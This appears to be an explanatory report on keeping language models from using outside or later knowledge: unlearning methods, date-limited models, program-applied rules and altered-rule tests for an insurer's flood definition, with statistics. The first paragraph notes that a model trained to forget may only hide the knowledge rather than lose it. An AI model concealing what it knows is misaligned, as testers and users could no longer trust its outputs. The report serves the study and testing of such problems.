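*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, by Merchant and Levy, describes a method meant to suppress particular knowledge without retraining the large model. It adjusts the model's token scores using two small models, one trained on information to forget and the other on information to keep. Merchant and Levy report that this removes both exact wording and general knowledge of the events to be forgotten. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that when a model is trained to forget, a tester cannot tell from its outputs whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only learned not to show it. This problem seems to apply to Merchant and Levy's method too.

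### Models trained only on earlier text

The surest way to keep later events out of a forecast is to use a model trained only on text from before they happened. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models, each only on text available by a certain date. The models still did well on standard language tests.

Date-limited models also help measure how much ordinary models gain from hindsight. Roy and colleagues report that their date-limited models earned about as much for the risk taken as a much larger ordinary model when both predicted next-day share returns from news. The ordinary model had the advantages of size and possible hindsight, so this suggests that hindsight added little in that task.

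Other studies disagree about how much leakage matters. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) cites DatedGPT, which found a significant gain from hindsight when models forecast returns from headlines. It also cites a study that found no gain when researchers used only a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that embeddings contain information about past inflation and unemployment. The amount of leakage therefore seems to depend on both the task and how researchers use the model.

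Retraining a leading model for each cutoff date would cost too much, so date-limited models are usually smaller. They also need correctly dated training text. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) cautions that a company's stated cutoff date is self-reported and not independently checked.

A date limit removes only knowledge of later events. A model trained only on text from before 2010 would still have learned the everyday meaning of "flood", so a date limit does not help when an insurer defines the word unusually.

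### Letting a program apply the rules

A model can read the documents while an ordinary program applies the rules. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of choosing cancer treatment from clinical guidelines in this way. The model reads the patient's record and fills in a form with a fixed set of possible values. The program then calculates the stage of the disease and follows the guideline's branches to select treatment options. Finally, the model writes a treatment plan within those options.

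The researchers tested whether better prompts could replace the program. Each method received the same patient information, including the correct stage, and had to choose the part of the guideline that applied.

| Method | All patients | Patients whose cancer had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of the options | 38.3% | 4.9% |
| Model with the guideline's rules quoted in the prompt | 59.5% | 49.1% |
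| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| Program applying the rules | 79.9% | 86.8% |

Supplying the exact rules raised agreement with the reference answers by 21.2 percentage points, and having a program apply them raised it by another 20.4. The program applied its rules consistently but did not reach 100% agreement, probably in part because those answers came from clinicians' treatment plans, which may depart from the guideline.

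This experiment doesn't measure leakage. The models were small, the guideline was not altered to contradict their training, and many errors could have come from poor reading or reasoning. But whatever caused the models' errors, the program cannot replace a written threshold with a more familiar one.

The size of the benefit also depends on the task. On one set of guideline questions, Qwen3-8B's agreement with the correct conclusion was 96.3% with the combined system, compared with 83.7% with the best alternative. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the gain was under half a percentage point, because several options could remain after the program applied the rules.

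#### Assumptions in the form

The program's accuracy is limited by the information it receives. In a test where the model also had to work out the facts about the stage, the full system chose the right part of the guideline 67.0% of the time. When a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the stage replaced the structured form, this fell to 24.7%, although the program had not changed.

In the flood claim, the model would enter the number of acres and properties that the water covered, and the program would check whether either was at least two, so the model could no longer omit the threshold. But if the report mentioned only that the neighbour had spent the morning pumping out her cellar, the model would still have to decide whether water had covered her property. If the report didn't mention the neighbours at all, the model might enter "one property" because that is the usual situation.

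The form therefore needs a "not stated" option and a space for the passage that supports each value. A claims handler can check values and passages much more easily than a finished verdict. Some judgement will remain, because the policy may not define "property" and a condition such as "reasonable care" cannot be reduced to comparing numbers.

Outside knowledge can also enter when a model writes the program. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 draft the code for the rules, then tested it on examples and reviewed it by hand. Without such a review, a drafting model could use the usual threshold instead of the one in the document. This error would affect every case, but it would be visible in the code.

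### A test with an altered rule

Most people who use a source limit cannot retrain a model or inspect its activity, but they can change the input and see whether the output changes as it should. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) did this with economic forecasts, giving several models the same statistics with either the real date or a false one. For the statistics available on 15 November 2008, every model gave lower forecasts for every indicator when the date was real.

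In a sample of the explanations, the researchers found hardly any direct references to later events. The model may still have used the real date to draw on knowledge of how the financial crisis developed. It may also have drawn on news already available to forecasters that November, so the difference was not necessarily all hindsight. But the difference did reveal an influence that was missing from the explanations.

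When the model must judge a case by a rule, a tester can change the rule and keep the case the same. An insurer could do this as follows.

1. Choose 100 claims that the policy covers but that would fall outside it under a stricter definition. If the stricter version requires five acres or five properties, each claim should involve at least two of one but fewer than five of both. A person should confirm both correct verdicts from the documents.
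2. Change the definition everywhere it appears in the policy, including examples and summaries.
3. Run every claim under both versions of the policy, with and without the source limit. Start a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.
4. Run the unaltered claims again with the same prompt, to see how often verdicts change for no reason.

The altered definition should be one an insurer might adopt. GPT-4o's difficulty with swapped answer keys depended heavily on how plausible those keys were, so a test with an absurd rule could give a misleading picture of ordinary use.

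Suppose the model judges all 100 claims correctly under the original policy, and the other runs give these results.

| Run | Verdicts that changed | Verdicts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter definition without the source limit | 60 | 40 |
| Stricter definition with the source limit | 85 | 15 |
| Original definition repeated | 3 | 97 |

The stricter definition should have changed every verdict, and repeating the task should have changed none. The source limit raised adherence from 60% to 85%, reducing failures from 40 to 15. In those 15 cases, the model would have paid claims that the policy didn't cover.

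#### Allowing for chance

Random variation can create a change or hide one. If it reverses a verdict with probability e, and the model really responds to the new rule in a share r of cases, the share of verdicts that change is

c = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e

which gives

r = (c − e) / (1 − 2e)

With e at 0.03, the corrected adherence is about 61% without the source limit and 87% with it. The correction assumes that chance reversals are equally common under both definitions. The correction changes the results little here, so random variation cannot explain most of the remaining failures.

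The improvement is also too large to be plausibly due to chance. Both runs use the same claims, so we can compare how many improved with how many got worse. Even in the least favourable case, where 40 improved and 15 got worse, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand tests.

The failure rate is less certain. With 15 failures in 100 claims, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 23%. The interval for the 3% rate of random change is roughly 1% to 8%. An insurer that needs precise figures would need to use more cases or repeat each one several times.

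#### Finding the cause of the failures

A verdict that fails to change may come from careless reading instead of leakage. To check, the insurer can rerun the failed claims with "flood" replaced by "Event W" everywhere. If the errors mostly disappear, the familiar word probably caused them. If they remain, careless reading becomes more likely, although the model may still have recognised a flood from the definition.

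The insurer can also loosen the rule. Under a definition that requires only one property, the flooded garden would be covered, which agrees with everyday usage. If the model follows this change reliably but often misses the stricter one, its learned meaning is probably affecting the verdict. For a fair comparison, the two sets of claims should be equally difficult.

A yes/no test can miss shifts too small to change the answer. For ratings and probabilities, the tester should compare the numbers across enough cases to distinguish a small but consistent shift from random variation. When an item's reputation might influence its rating, the tester can compare its rating with that of a closely matched invented item.

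#### Why a clean result is not proof

Suppose all 100 verdicts had changed correctly. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that fails occasionally can pass 100 cases by luck. If it fails with probability p, its chance of passing n independent cases is

(1 − p)^n

If 100 test cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.95% at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 cases would have a 5% chance of producing no failures. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this limit, giving 3% here. An insurer that handles 10,000 similar claims a year could therefore still have about 300 wrong verdicts a year. Reducing the limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without a failure.

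This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the insurer had taken 20 claims and reworded each one five times, the results within each group of five would probably be similar. In the worst case, the test would provide no more evidence than 20 separate claims, and the failure rate could be as high as 14%.

The test cases also have to resemble those the model will handle later. A model that correctly applies a stricter flood definition may still fail with an unusual definition of theft, or with a longer policy that puts more text between the rule and the claim. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* similarly notes that a memory test shows only what the model recalls when asked in one particular way. It also recommends reassessing every new version of a model, since each may have learned different things.
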